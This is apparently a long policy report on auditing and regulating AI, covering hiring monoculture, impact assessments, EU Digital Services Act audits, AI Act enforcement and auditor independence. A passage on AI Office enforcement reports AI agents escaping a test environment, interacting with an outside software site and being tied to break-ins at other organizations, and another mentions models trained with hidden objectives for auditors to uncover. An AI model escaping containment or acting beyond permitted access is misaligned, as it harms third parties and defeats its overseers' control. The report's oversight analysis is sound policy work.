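Chen's figure rests on only 17 problems, but he also shows mathematically that comparing models two at a time can't establish how often all of them fail together. Suppose three models each get half the questions wrong. If either exactly one or all three fail on each question, and the four possible patterns are equally likely, any two models look independent, yet all three fail together on a quarter of the questions. If instead either none or exactly two fail, again with four equally likely patterns, any two still look independent, but the three never all fail together. A regulator who wants to know how many applicants are rejected by every employer therefore needs all the employers' decisions on the same applicants.

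*Pluralis v0.1* (2026), which tests how models handle different languages and cultures, gives a simple example of a shared failure. The testers showed three leading models a picture of camphor cubes, which are poisonous, and asked in Tamil whether they could eat them. All three identified the cubes as sugar, so a user who checked one model's answer with another of the three would have got the same mistake.

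Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, give a good reason for caution about such measurements. When they allowed for some questions being harder than others, much of the excess agreement in earlier data disappeared, and in some cases it reversed. If every model fails a hard mathematics problem, that may tell us little about monoculture. But they also found that OpenAI's models seemed unrelated when compared only with each other, and that the similarity appeared only after they added more varied models. When all the models in a narrow group fail a question because they share a weakness, an analyst can easily conclude that the question is hard.

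The dispute matters less to job applicants. A statistician could classify applicants with unusual career histories as "hard" cases and conclude, correctly in a sense, that the ten models make independent errors. But those applicants are qualified, and about a third of them still get rejected by all ten.

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) investigates where the similarity in hiring decisions comes from. The study asked ten open models from different companies to choose between pairs of applicants, before and after post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. Post-training raised the share of applicants rejected by at least nine of the ten models from 5.6 to 17.3 per cent. Most of this increase probably came from the models becoming better at judging qualifications, which employers would welcome. But eight of the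 ten also shifted against older applicants. After post-training, about 20 per cent of applicants over 40 were rejected by nearly all the models, compared with 14.5 per cent of younger ones.

### The case for a shared model

Some economists doubt that monoculture does much harm overall. If there are ten vacancies, ten people will get jobs whichever software the employers use. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, people who were hired got jobs they liked better when every firm used the same model, because favoured applicants received several offers and could choose. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) adds that one shared algorithm could in principle combine all the information that separate algorithms hold, and so judge everyone better. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the welfare loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that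 monoculture poses no grave risk to overall welfare there.

These are good arguments about averages, but they apply less well to people whom every system ranks near the bottom. In the 2022 paper, Bommasani and colleagues argue that losing one job opportunity is not much of an injustice, whereas losing all of them can exclude a person from a normal place in society. On this view, the harm rises steeply as the last few chances disappear, and a measure that adds up everyone's gains and losses will understate it. They also accept that an employer may have good reasons to reject someone, and that some people may be unsuitable for a whole profession.

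### Harms too small to trace

Unlike a correlated failure, diffuse harm can occur without anyone being able to identify a particular victim. Suppose fifty million people get slightly slanted political answers from chatbots, and the slant changes the vote of one in 1,000. That would change 50,000 votes, but an experiment would need about four million people in each of two groups to detect the effect reliably. An auditor could measure the slant in the answers much more easily, but would have to guess its effect on the vote.

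AI products may also cause harm that tests of their performance don't measure. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found growths in 28 per cent before the clinics introduced it and 22 per cent afterwards. The study was not a randomized experiment, so differences between patients may explain part of the fall. But if doctors do lose skill by relying on the software, an auditor who tests only how well they do with it will miss the loss.

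Sometimes every user benefits from AI, and harm appears only in the combined effect of their use. In a 2024 experiment, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that writers who took ideas from a language model produced stories that readers rated more highly but that were more alike. If the same thing happens to political speeches and newspaper columns, each may be better written while public debate becomes narrower. Similarly, an employer that stops hiring juniors because software can do their tasks may be making a sensible decision, but if most employers do so, the profession will eventually run short of experienced people. People disagree about whether some of these changes are harms, and an auditor has no special authority to settle that.

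Even a proven harm may be hard to attribute. California's Supreme Court faced this problem in 1980, in a suit by women whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy. The women could show that the drug had injured them but not which company had made their mothers' pills. The court allowed them to recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to each one's market share. This was workable because the companies had sold essentially the same drug and the injuries were clear. Chatbots with slightly different leanings are different products, and nobody can identify the voters they swayed. One company also can't always fix such a problem alone, as Bommasani and colleagues noted about overlapping rejections.

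### What impact assessments ask

Impact assessments seem better suited to these harms than audits, because an assessor can ask about effects on people who never use the product. Canada has one of the most developed assessment systems. Its federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use software to make or help make administrative decisions about people and businesses.

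Staff answer roughly a hundred questions, mostly multiple-choice, about the decision, the people it affects, the data and how easily someone could reverse a mistake. The answers produce a risk score. Staff also earn points for precautions, such as consulting outsiders and testing for bias, and earning at least 80 per cent of the available points cuts the risk score by 15 per cent. The final score puts the system in one of four levels, each with its own duties. At the top two, a human must make the final decision. The department publishes the results and must update the assessment when the system changes.

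A system that scores 56 per cent belongs in the third level, but enough precautions lower its score to about 48 per cent and move it to the second, where software may decide alone. The department also answers the questions itself. Unlike the results of a private audit, however, these results are published in one place, so an outsider can read them together and notice that several departments depend on similar software.

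The European Union's AI Act requires some organizations that use high-risk systems to assess the impact on fundamental rights. This requirement should begin to apply in December 2027, along with the other high-risk rules. Before first using a system, the organization must describe how and how often it will use it, who is likely to be affected, what specific harms they face, how people will oversee the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong. It then reports the results to the national market surveillance authority. The requirement covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to assess people's credit or to price life and health insurance. It does not cover ordinary private employers, so most likely none of the ten employers would have to do an assessment.

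Even where the duty to assess impacts applies, assessments that are each correct in isolation can be wrong when taken together. If fifty banks use the same credit model, each can reasonably write that people it turns down can apply to another bank. But those alternatives no longer exist, because the other banks use the same model. The authority that receives the assessments could notice this, but only if someone there compares them.

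### What environmental review learned about cumulative effects

Environmental regulators have dealt with this problem for decades. A 1969 law requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. Regulations from 1978 required them to include cumulative impacts, which could come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions". An agency considering a new factory on a river had to add the factory's pollution to that of existing factories and any others it could reasonably foresee, whoever owned them. Applied to the fifty banks, this rule would require each bank to find out how many of the others used the same model.

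The United States has since narrowed this approach. In February 2025 the White House's Council on Environmental Quality moved to withdraw its regulations, including those on cumulative effects. In May the Supreme Court ruled on a planned 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of north-eastern Utah. Opponents objected that the responsible agency had not properly studied the extra drilling and refining the railway might cause. The Court held that the agency didn't have to study them, because they were separate projects over which it had no authority. All eight justices who took part agreed with the result.

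The ruling reflects a real difficulty, because an assessor who must follow every consequence through the whole economy may never finish. The agency's report on the railway already ran to some 3,600 pages. A bank asked to forecast what AI will do to society would face the same problem. But if every assessor may leave out effects that someone else controls, nobody assesses the total effect. It seems more sensible to give that job to a public body and require each company to supply its part of the data.

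Environmental forecasts have also proved fairly inaccurate. In the 1980s Paul Culhane and two colleagues checked 239 forecasts from 29 American impact statements. Fewer than a third were clearly accurate, although few were plainly wrong, partly because so many were vague. In 1991 Ralf Buckley reported that testable numerical predictions in Australian statements had an average accuracy of 44 per cent. They were less accurate where the damage was worse than predicted (33 per cent) than where it was as predicted or milder (53 per cent). Assessors of AI have a much shorter record to learn from and will probably do worse. A poor forecast can still be useful if writing it leads a company to change a bad plan, but it is weak evidence that a plan is safe.

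### The case for moving beyond audits

AI Now's 2023 argument that governments should move beyond audits altogether rests partly on its worry that audits strengthen the industry's leaders. Auditors check whether a product works properly, and by then it may be too late to ask whether anyone should be using it. The largest companies can afford audits, help write the standards and control the data, while people with far less money have to find and prove the harm. Legislators who have passed an audit law may also feel that they have dealt with the problem.

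AI Now later developed the alternative with Accountable Tech and EPIC. They called for clear prohibitions that regulators could easily enforce, and for rules that make companies prove their systems are harmless. AI Now's later work has focused more on who owns the computing power, data and models. The example of the ten employers considerably strengthens this argument, because their problem is that they all depend on one supplier, and certifying the supplier's model doesn't change that. Certification may even increase the dependence if it leads another employer to buy the model.

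This is a convincing argument against relying on audits alone, but a less convincing one against having them, because a government that wants to limit dependence on one model first has to know who uses it and whose errors overlap. Bommasani and colleagues note that American agencies mostly can't learn this from the employment data they collect, which is aggregated and anonymous. Market shares don't reveal it either, since models from different companies may reject the same people. The 2026 study was possible only because pymetrics agreed to open its records, and the researchers worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from doing the same.

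Bone and colleagues conclude that auditing models one at a time is not enough, but they still propose an audit, standardized so that regulators can compare firms. This could be quite cheap. If the ten employers' auditors all used the same 1,000 test résumés and recorded every decision, a regulator could combine the ten files and count the applicants whom all ten rejected. Existing rules on hiring audits, such as New York City's, do not require this. The critics could fairly reply that a regulator may collect the figures and do nothing. A ban would also be simpler than measurement for uses that are unacceptable however well the software works.

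### Tools for a whole system

Bank regulators have the most experience in supervising firms that could fail together. In 2009 American regulators asked how the 19 largest banks would cope with the same severe recession, and found that ten of them needed about $75 billion in extra capital in total. They could add up the results because every bank faced the same scenario. A regulator of AI could similarly ask every hospital or employer in a region what it would do if the most widely used model stopped working for a week, or began to make one particular mistake.

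Stress tests only cover scenarios that somebody has thought of, though, so like other tests they can miss unforeseen dangers. They can also create systemic risk by making the firms they test more alike. In 2013 Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, warned of a "model monoculture" if banks copied the Fed's own models. Similarly, AI developers who all trained their systems to pass one official test could end up with the same blind spots.

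A register of who depends on which model would make it easier to choose scenarios. European financial firms already have to keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers, and in November 2025 the EU's financial supervisors designated 19 suppliers as critical. An AI register would also need to list the foundation model behind each product, since ten hiring products with different names may run on the same one. Goodman's proposed registry of high-risk deployments could serve this purpose if it recorded the underlying model. Regulators would still need a common test, because the registry would show which systems share a supplier but not whether they make the same errors.

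Governments could also limit concentration directly. International banking rules generally keep a bank's exposure to any one borrower below 25 per cent of its core capital, and a similar rule could cap the share of vacancies in an occupation that one model may screen. In the simulation by Kim and colleagues, twenty firms filled the same kind of job, and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If all the firms used one model, 75 per cent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm picked a model at random, the figure was about 20 per cent, and if the firms' rankings were unrelated, it would be 0.3 per cent. A cap would therefore help a lot, but most of the applicants still left without interviews would miss out because different models rank people similarly. A cap would also force some employers to use a worse model.

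Developers may be able to make their models less similar. Bone and colleagues suggest that firms create their own post-training data instead of using the same public sets, and *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) proposes a way to train accurate models while limiting how often they fail together. Market rules also matter. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulated freight markets in which AI agents began in extreme agreement about whom to hire, but how long the agreement lasted depended on how prices, capacity and ratings responded.

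These tools are less useful against diffuse harm, because there is no single failure to simulate and possibly no dominant supplier. Long-running public surveys of skills, job searches and political opinions are probably a better start. Governments could also ask companies to introduce major products in some regions before others, so that researchers can compare the regions. This would still miss small effects, and the comparison would be less reliable because people in different regions read the same news and use the same internet.

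As a simple remedy, each of the ten employers could also have a person read a random tenth of the applications its software rejects. If those readers recognized every qualified applicant, the share of qualified people shut out everywhere by a single shared model would fall from 20 per cent to about 7 per cent (0.2 × 0.9¹⁰). No employer has much reason to start, because it would pay for the extra reading while most of the benefit went to applicants the other nine had turned away.

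## What Europe's audits of systemic risk have shown

Two European laws make companies look for harms to society as a whole. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs online platforms, also makes them hire an auditor to check their work. Platforms published the first two rounds of these audits in late 2024 and late 2025. The AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models do not require a yearly audit, but the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

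The DSA audits are the closest thing so far to a trial of auditing AI for systemic risks, because auditors had to judge how well companies had assessed harms that have no agreed measure, such as damage to public debate. However, social networks differ from frontier models in many ways.

### What platforms have to do

The DSA imposes its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union, about a tenth of the EU's population. Article 34 requires each of them to assess four groups of systemic risk at least once a year: the spread of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to public debate, elections and public security; and gender-based violence and harm to public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being. Each company must consider how its recommendation system, moderation, advertising and use of data contribute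 to these risks. It must also assess the risks again before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. Article 35 requires the company to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds.

Much of this is diffuse harm, such as the effect on a teenager of seeing hundreds of videos about extreme dieting. The American state laws on frontier models don't cover such harm, so the DSA is far more ambitious in this respect.

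Under Article 37, a platform must hire an outside firm every year to check whether the platform has met its duties, from handling complaints to managing systemic risk. The auditor's conclusion on each duty is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The auditor recommends any improvements needed, and the platform has a month to adopt them or explain why it hasn't. The platform later publishes the risk assessment, the audit report and its reply, with confidential passages removed. The European Commission's rules for these audits gave auditors a special role in assessing compliance early on, but the Commission makes its own findings and can fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover whatever the auditor concluded.

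### X and its two auditors

In December 2023 the Commission opened formal proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, partly over its handling of systemic risk. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one in the first round to give negative conclusions on these duties, according to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*

FTI found that X had not properly examined how its recommendation system, moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X said it had assessed the risks from data separately, but could not produce the assessment. FTI also objected that X had listed its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy only as a precaution. Under this policy, X leaves more borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. FTI thought the policy could also add to the risk, since some of those posts would otherwise have been removed, and expected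 X to assess both effects.

X did not adopt FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. It argued that the Commission was still investigating, that the meaning of the rules was uncertain, and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. For the second round, X hired another firm, BDO, which reached no conclusion on the duties the Commission was investigating. Albert sees this as a sign that a platform can replace an inconvenient auditor with a more deferential one. The timing makes his suspicion reasonable, although changing auditors is legal and some other European audit rules require it from time to time.

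FTI's audit was the toughest of the first round, but its objections were mostly about missing analysis. FTI did not measure whether X's recommendation system had spread illegal posts or distorted an election. Its objection to "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" came closest to the substance, because FTI disputed X's reasoning instead of only asking for another document.

### What the auditors concluded

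The first round produced 19 reports. EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the largest accountancy firms, wrote 17 of them. The second round produced 23, because the Commission had brought more platforms under the rules. Temu and XNXX also owed reports but had not published them by December 2025.

Nineteen of the 23 second-round reports gave an overall negative opinion, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). The pornography site Stripchat received the only fully positive opinion. Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and the auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion. For the first round, KPMG's percentages work out to 16 negative reports out of 19, while Compact's *From regulation to reality* reports 18.

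These results look harsher than they are, because a single failed duty generally makes the overall opinion negative. A platform with an independent 6 per cent chance of failing each of 50 duties would pass them all only about 5 per cent of the time (0.94⁵⁰). The overall opinion can also depend on how the auditor treats open investigations. BDO gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations, although every conclusion it reached on an individual duty was positive or positive with comments. Facebook's and Instagram's auditors faced the same difficulty and gave no overall opinion.

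The conclusions on individual duties are therefore more informative. Across all of them, negative conclusions fell from 11 to 6 per cent between the two rounds, and fully positive ones rose from 72 to 79 per cent. The duties on systemic risk did much worse in the second round:

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify and assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
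| Consider how the platform's own systems contribute | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Take measures against the risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

By contrast, 87 per cent of platforms received a fully positive conclusion on keeping the documents behind their risk assessments. Auditors were also much more willing to fail platforms on duties they could check directly. For example, 43 per cent of conclusions were negative on the duty to promptly tell anyone who reports illegal content what the platform decided and how to challenge the decision. These negative conclusions show that the auditors were not simply lenient. On systemic risk, they seem to have lacked a clear idea of what would count as failure, and KPMG itself attributes the many comments to the broad and subjective wording of Articles 34 and 35.

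### What auditors declined to judge

In the first round, auditors refused to reach a conclusion on the main systemic-risk duties for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, had advised auditors that they should often withhold judgement on a duty the Commission was already investigating because, it said, the Commission might hold important evidence the auditor had not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them. The advice makes sense for an accountancy firm, but it removes the independent check where a regulator already suspects something is wrong. The lawyer Daniel Holznagel doubts that the DSA allows it.

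TikTok's case shows what readers can lose when an auditor gives no opinion. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, an ultranationalist, unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election, and local groups accused TikTok of amplifying him. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the result, and the Commission opened an investigation into how TikTok had handled risks to elections. EFF, an American digital-rights group, uses the case to examine how useful the DSA's reports are. TikTok published its first audit report within days of the vote. The auditor could not have covered the election itself, but might have told readers whether TikTok's general precautions were adequate if it had not withheld its opinion because of an earlier investigation.

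The Commission's decisions are hard to compare with the audits because auditors often gave no opinion on the same points. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for a misleading verification badge, an inadequate public archive of advertisements, and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. According to KPMG, second-round auditors gave no negative conclusions on researchers' access to data, partly because of limited testing and open investigations. Yet the Commission fined X partly over that access, and had already reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok were in breach too. AliExpress's auditor withheld judgement on systemic risk, and in June 2025 the Commission provisionally found that the company had not properly assessed or limited the risk of illegal products. The auditors do not seem to have contradicted the Commission in these cases, but without their opinions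 the audits were not much use as an early warning.

FTI's verdict on X might have provided a clearer comparison, but when Albert wrote in December 2025, two years after the proceedings began, the Commission had not decided whether X had broken its systemic-risk duties. It had also been slow in other cases. By KPMG's count in January 2026, it had sent platforms 58 requests for information and opened 15 investigations. Three of the investigations had ended, two with binding promises from the platform and one with a fine.

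### Checking the paperwork or the harm

Critics of the first round of audits mostly complained that auditors had checked procedures. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* concluded that both the assessments and the audits paid too little attention to how a platform's design creates risk, and were vague about data, measurements and methods. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) highlighted compliance benchmarks that the platforms had defined themselves. An auditor who uses such a benchmark is in much the same position as one who checks an American developer against its own safety framework.

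Auditors avoided questions of substance, for example about the duty to assess important new features. Albert found at least three first-round audits, of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, in which the auditor recommended a clearer internal policy on when such an assessment is necessary. To say that a platform should have assessed a particular feature, the auditor would have had to decide what counts as a critical impact, which nobody had defined.

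Audit methods also varied. KPMG found that auditors described their testing inconsistently, and that some looked mainly at a platform's internal controls while others tested the results. Solarova and Pecher (2026), who examined audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, note that little is known about how well such audits ensure compliance. Part of the difficulty is that the risks differ so much that one method is unlikely to suit both counterfeit goods and gender-based violence. Dahlgren and Wagner (2025) compare a range of quantitative and qualitative methods for auditing such risks.

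The Commission's case against the shopping site Temu shows that a more direct test is possible. Mystery shoppers working for the investigation found that customers were very likely to come across illegal products, including baby toys and small electronics. Temu's risk assessment had relied on general information about the industry. In July 2025 the Commission provisionally found that Temu had failed to assess the risk properly. The Commission had looked for the harm first and then checked whether the company's account of it was accurate. An auditor could do the same on a social network by setting up accounts posing as 13-year-olds and recording what the recommendation system shows them. This works less well for elections, because the effect on votes is hard to measure.

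Defenders of the DSA can point to some real changes. Several platforms have stopped showing minors any advertisements, which KPMG attributes to caution about the ban on profiling them. The duty to assess new features also helped end TikTok Lite's rewards programme, which paid users in points for watching videos and inviting friends. TikTok launched the programme in France and Spain in April 2024 without the required assessment. The Commission objected that it might be addictive, and by August TikTok had promised to withdraw it permanently from the European Union. A duty to produce a document can therefore have a considerable effect on what platforms do if a regulator acts quickly when the document is missing. The Commission tried a similar approach to AI in January 2026, when it began investigating whether X had assessed the risks of its chatbot Grok before adding new features.

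Publishing the risk assessments and audits has also helped. *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) describes how regulators read those from the first year together to identify the risks that recurred across platforms.

### Whether repetition improved the reports

KPMG thinks the second round was better. By then, most platforms had set up a general system for assessing risk, whereas many had lacked a formal one a year earlier. Negative conclusions on recommendation systems fell from between 13 and 25 per cent, depending on the duty, to zero. KPMG does many of these audits, so it has an interest in showing that they work, but it also reports that some failures became more common. Negative conclusions about notifying people who report content, for example, nearly tripled from 15 per cent.

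The overall trend is less reliable than it looks. KPMG's percentages for all duties exclude the conclusions that auditors withheld, so the figures improve when a platform replaces a critical auditor with one that withholds its conclusions. The second round also included four new platforms. Wikipedia kept the same auditor but went from no negative conclusions to the highest share of any platform. That auditor had judged whole articles of the law at once, and KPMG counted each verdict once for every duty in the article, which exaggerates the change.

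Liberties and EPD, two European civil-society groups, compared what the platforms wrote about public debate and elections in the two rounds. In its summary, EPD reports "no meaningful evolution". Platforms continued to blame systemic risks on outsiders who misuse their services and largely ignored the role of their own design. EPD and KPMG may both be right, since EPD looked at the content of the assessments on a single group of risks, while KPMG counted auditors' opinions about compliance. Auditors had mostly asked for better documentation and more formal procedures, and the platforms improved in those areas.

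Politics may also have slowed improvement. Tech Policy Press' *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA* notes that Meta loosened its rules on derogatory language in early 2025 and that the US government has attacked the DSA as censorship. An auditor who called the looser rules a risk to public debate would be taking sides in an argument between governments. AI auditors would face less political conflict when judging whether a model helps people make biological weapons, which hardly anybody defends, but just as much when judging a chatbot's political slant.

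### The AI Act's rules for powerful models

The AI Act's narrower definition of systemic risk applies only to models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The developer must notify the Commission and can argue that its model is an exception.

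The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the size of its training data and its number of users. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* says that a panel of 60 independent scientists can prompt the Commission to do so by issuing an alert, which a simple majority must approve. This is useful for emergent capabilities. If a fairly small model turned out to be unexpectedly good at planning attacks on the electricity grid, the panel could ask the Commission to treat it like a much larger one, and legislators would not need to change the law.

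Once a model counts as having systemic risk, its developer must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents without undue delay and keep the model secure. The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice that independent experts drew up and the Commission published in July 2025. Developers who do not sign it must show in some other way that they meet these requirements.

The Code's chapter on safety and security names four risks that every signatory must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code suggests looking at areas such as critical infrastructure, public mental health and democratic processes. Their tests must include some open-ended searching for unexpected behaviour and emergent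 properties. For the model that can plan an attack on transformers, the Code clearly improves on the standards that Illinois auditors will apply, because the developer would at least have to consider whether its model endangered infrastructure. The developer could still miss the danger if it consulted an engineer without the relevant expertise.

The Code normally also requires independent outside evaluators to test a model. A developer can do without them if it has searched early and failed to find anyone qualified, or if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the whole process. The second exception avoids repeating the process for minor updates. But the developer shows that the two models are similar partly through benchmark scores, which don't reveal untested abilities, so the exception could remove outside evaluators when unexpected abilities are hardest to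 detect.

Signatories also define their own levels of risk and decide which are acceptable, although they must justify these choices to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. A similar arrangement left DSA auditors with little to check against. But outside evaluators under the Code test the model itself, so they are less likely to spend their time on whether the company filed the right documents. They can also measure how much a model helps with a cyberattack more directly than anyone can measure harm to public debate.

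The signatories the Commission listed in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but no leading Chinese developer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models itself or through experts it appoints, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a developer for a misleading answer or for refusing access to a model (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how developers must provide that access and how the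 Commission chooses its experts. Because the Commission appoints the experts, a developer cannot dismiss one whose findings it dislikes, which avoids one weakness of the DSA audits.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 developers received one. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions, and the subjects included security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. By 10 September, the European Union's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

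Incidents soon took up much of the office's attention. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's agents escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes software, and that OpenAI had not reported this although the AI Act required it to. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's break-ins at other organizations. The office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

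The companies' lawyers may have a good argument, because the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the break-ins happened during tests. The Commission told Soares that developers have duties from the main training run until they retire the model. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher in Brussels, replied that the Act is a law about products, so it is unclear how the office's powers apply to a model that is not on sale. If the companies win, the most capable models could be outside the rules while their developers know least about them.

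Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, believes the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but not the resources or political backing. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin sees another problem with threatening to remove a model, because a developer can say it has shut the model down and is now using a different one.

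Four months is too short to judge the office by its fines. But the Commission took two years from opening its case against X to impose the first penalty. At that pace, it would rule on the break-ins of summer 2026 around the end of 2028. By then, the developers will probably have replaced the models involved several times.

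## Who chooses, pays and qualifies the auditor

The Digital Services Act leaves each platform to hire its own auditor, so X could replace the one that had criticized it. As in most audit systems, the company being audited picks the auditor, agrees the fee and decides whether to renew the contract, which gives an auditor who wants to be rehired a reason to please it.

An auditor can favor the company that hired it without lying. Someone hired to look for unlisted abilities in a model can search less thoroughly, and the report will read much like one from a team that searched thoroughly and found nothing. This makes the conflict of interest harder to police for emergent capabilities than for financial accounts, where a second accountant can count the money again. The best evidence on how much this conflict distorts audits comes from factories in western India.

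### A trial with pollution auditors

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Most of the plants had to hire a private firm, whose staff visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's water and air, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. Auditors needed relevant degrees, had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless and barely reviewed them.

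*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of a different arrangement, run with the regulator. The researchers randomly chose about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to come under new terms for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the auditors' pay also depended on accuracy. The half whose readings were closest to the engineers' got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

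Near the end of the trial the engineers also repeated readings at plants that still hired their own auditors, without telling the auditors beforehand.

| | Plant hired its own auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| False reports that a reading was within the legal limit | 29% | 5% |
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings of airborne particles just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

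"Just under" means between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. Under the old terms, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, while the engineers found that 59 per cent exceeded it. The new terms eliminated most, but not all, of the false reporting.

Some audit firms, including 15 of 34 in the second year, worked under both sets of terms at once. The same firm reported more pollution at plants the researchers had assigned it to than at plants that had hired it. This is probably the most informative result, because it means the trial's effect did not come just from attracting more honest firms.

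About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution at the plants with assigned auditors was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the comparison plants, or roughly a fifth of the usual spread between readings. A few very dirty comparison plants account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme 1 per cent of readings shrinks it by almost half. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is because honest reports changed what plants did only where the owners expected a penalty. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

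The researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers hadn't randomized its timing. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. If nobody checked the work, an auditor could take a higher fee without doing more. Even with some checking, an auditor who still depended on clients for the next contract would gain from a reputation for leniency. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the costs at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300.

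### What carries over to AI

Certification, required qualifications and compulsory rotation are often suggested for AI auditors. All three were already in force at the plants where auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as legal. They may be worth having, but they did little there while the client still chose and paid the auditor, and that lesson applies almost directly to AI.

The back-checks would work less well for AI audits. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney ten days later and expect a similar reading. A government could rerun a developer's benchmarks or reread a sample of its transcripts. But two honest teams searching a model for abilities that aren't on a checklist may find different things, and if their bonuses depended on agreeing, both would have a reason to stick to standard tests.

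Planting flaws for the auditor to find may be a better check. Duflo and colleagues cite the economist David Rahman's theoretical proposal for a contract in which an inspector's employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. Marks and colleagues did something close to this when they gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to discover it. A regulator could hide ten flaws in a copy of a developer's model. An auditor who finds any given flaw half the time would find eight or more of the ten only about 5 per cent of the time, so a high score would be decent evidence of skill and effort. However, the test would cover only flaws that the regulator had thought of, and the auditor must not be able to tell the doctored copy from an ordinary one.

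Random checks would also be less likely to catch an AI auditor who did only a few audits. The engineers in Gujarat repeated 20 per cent of readings, so they had about an 89 per cent chance of repeating at least one of ten that an auditor had falsified (1 − 0.8¹⁰). An AI auditor with one client and one opinion a year would face a 20 per cent chance, so an AI regulator would have to repeat a much larger share of the work. Random assignment would also be less effective with only a few qualified auditors, because a developer might guess in one or two tries which one it would get.

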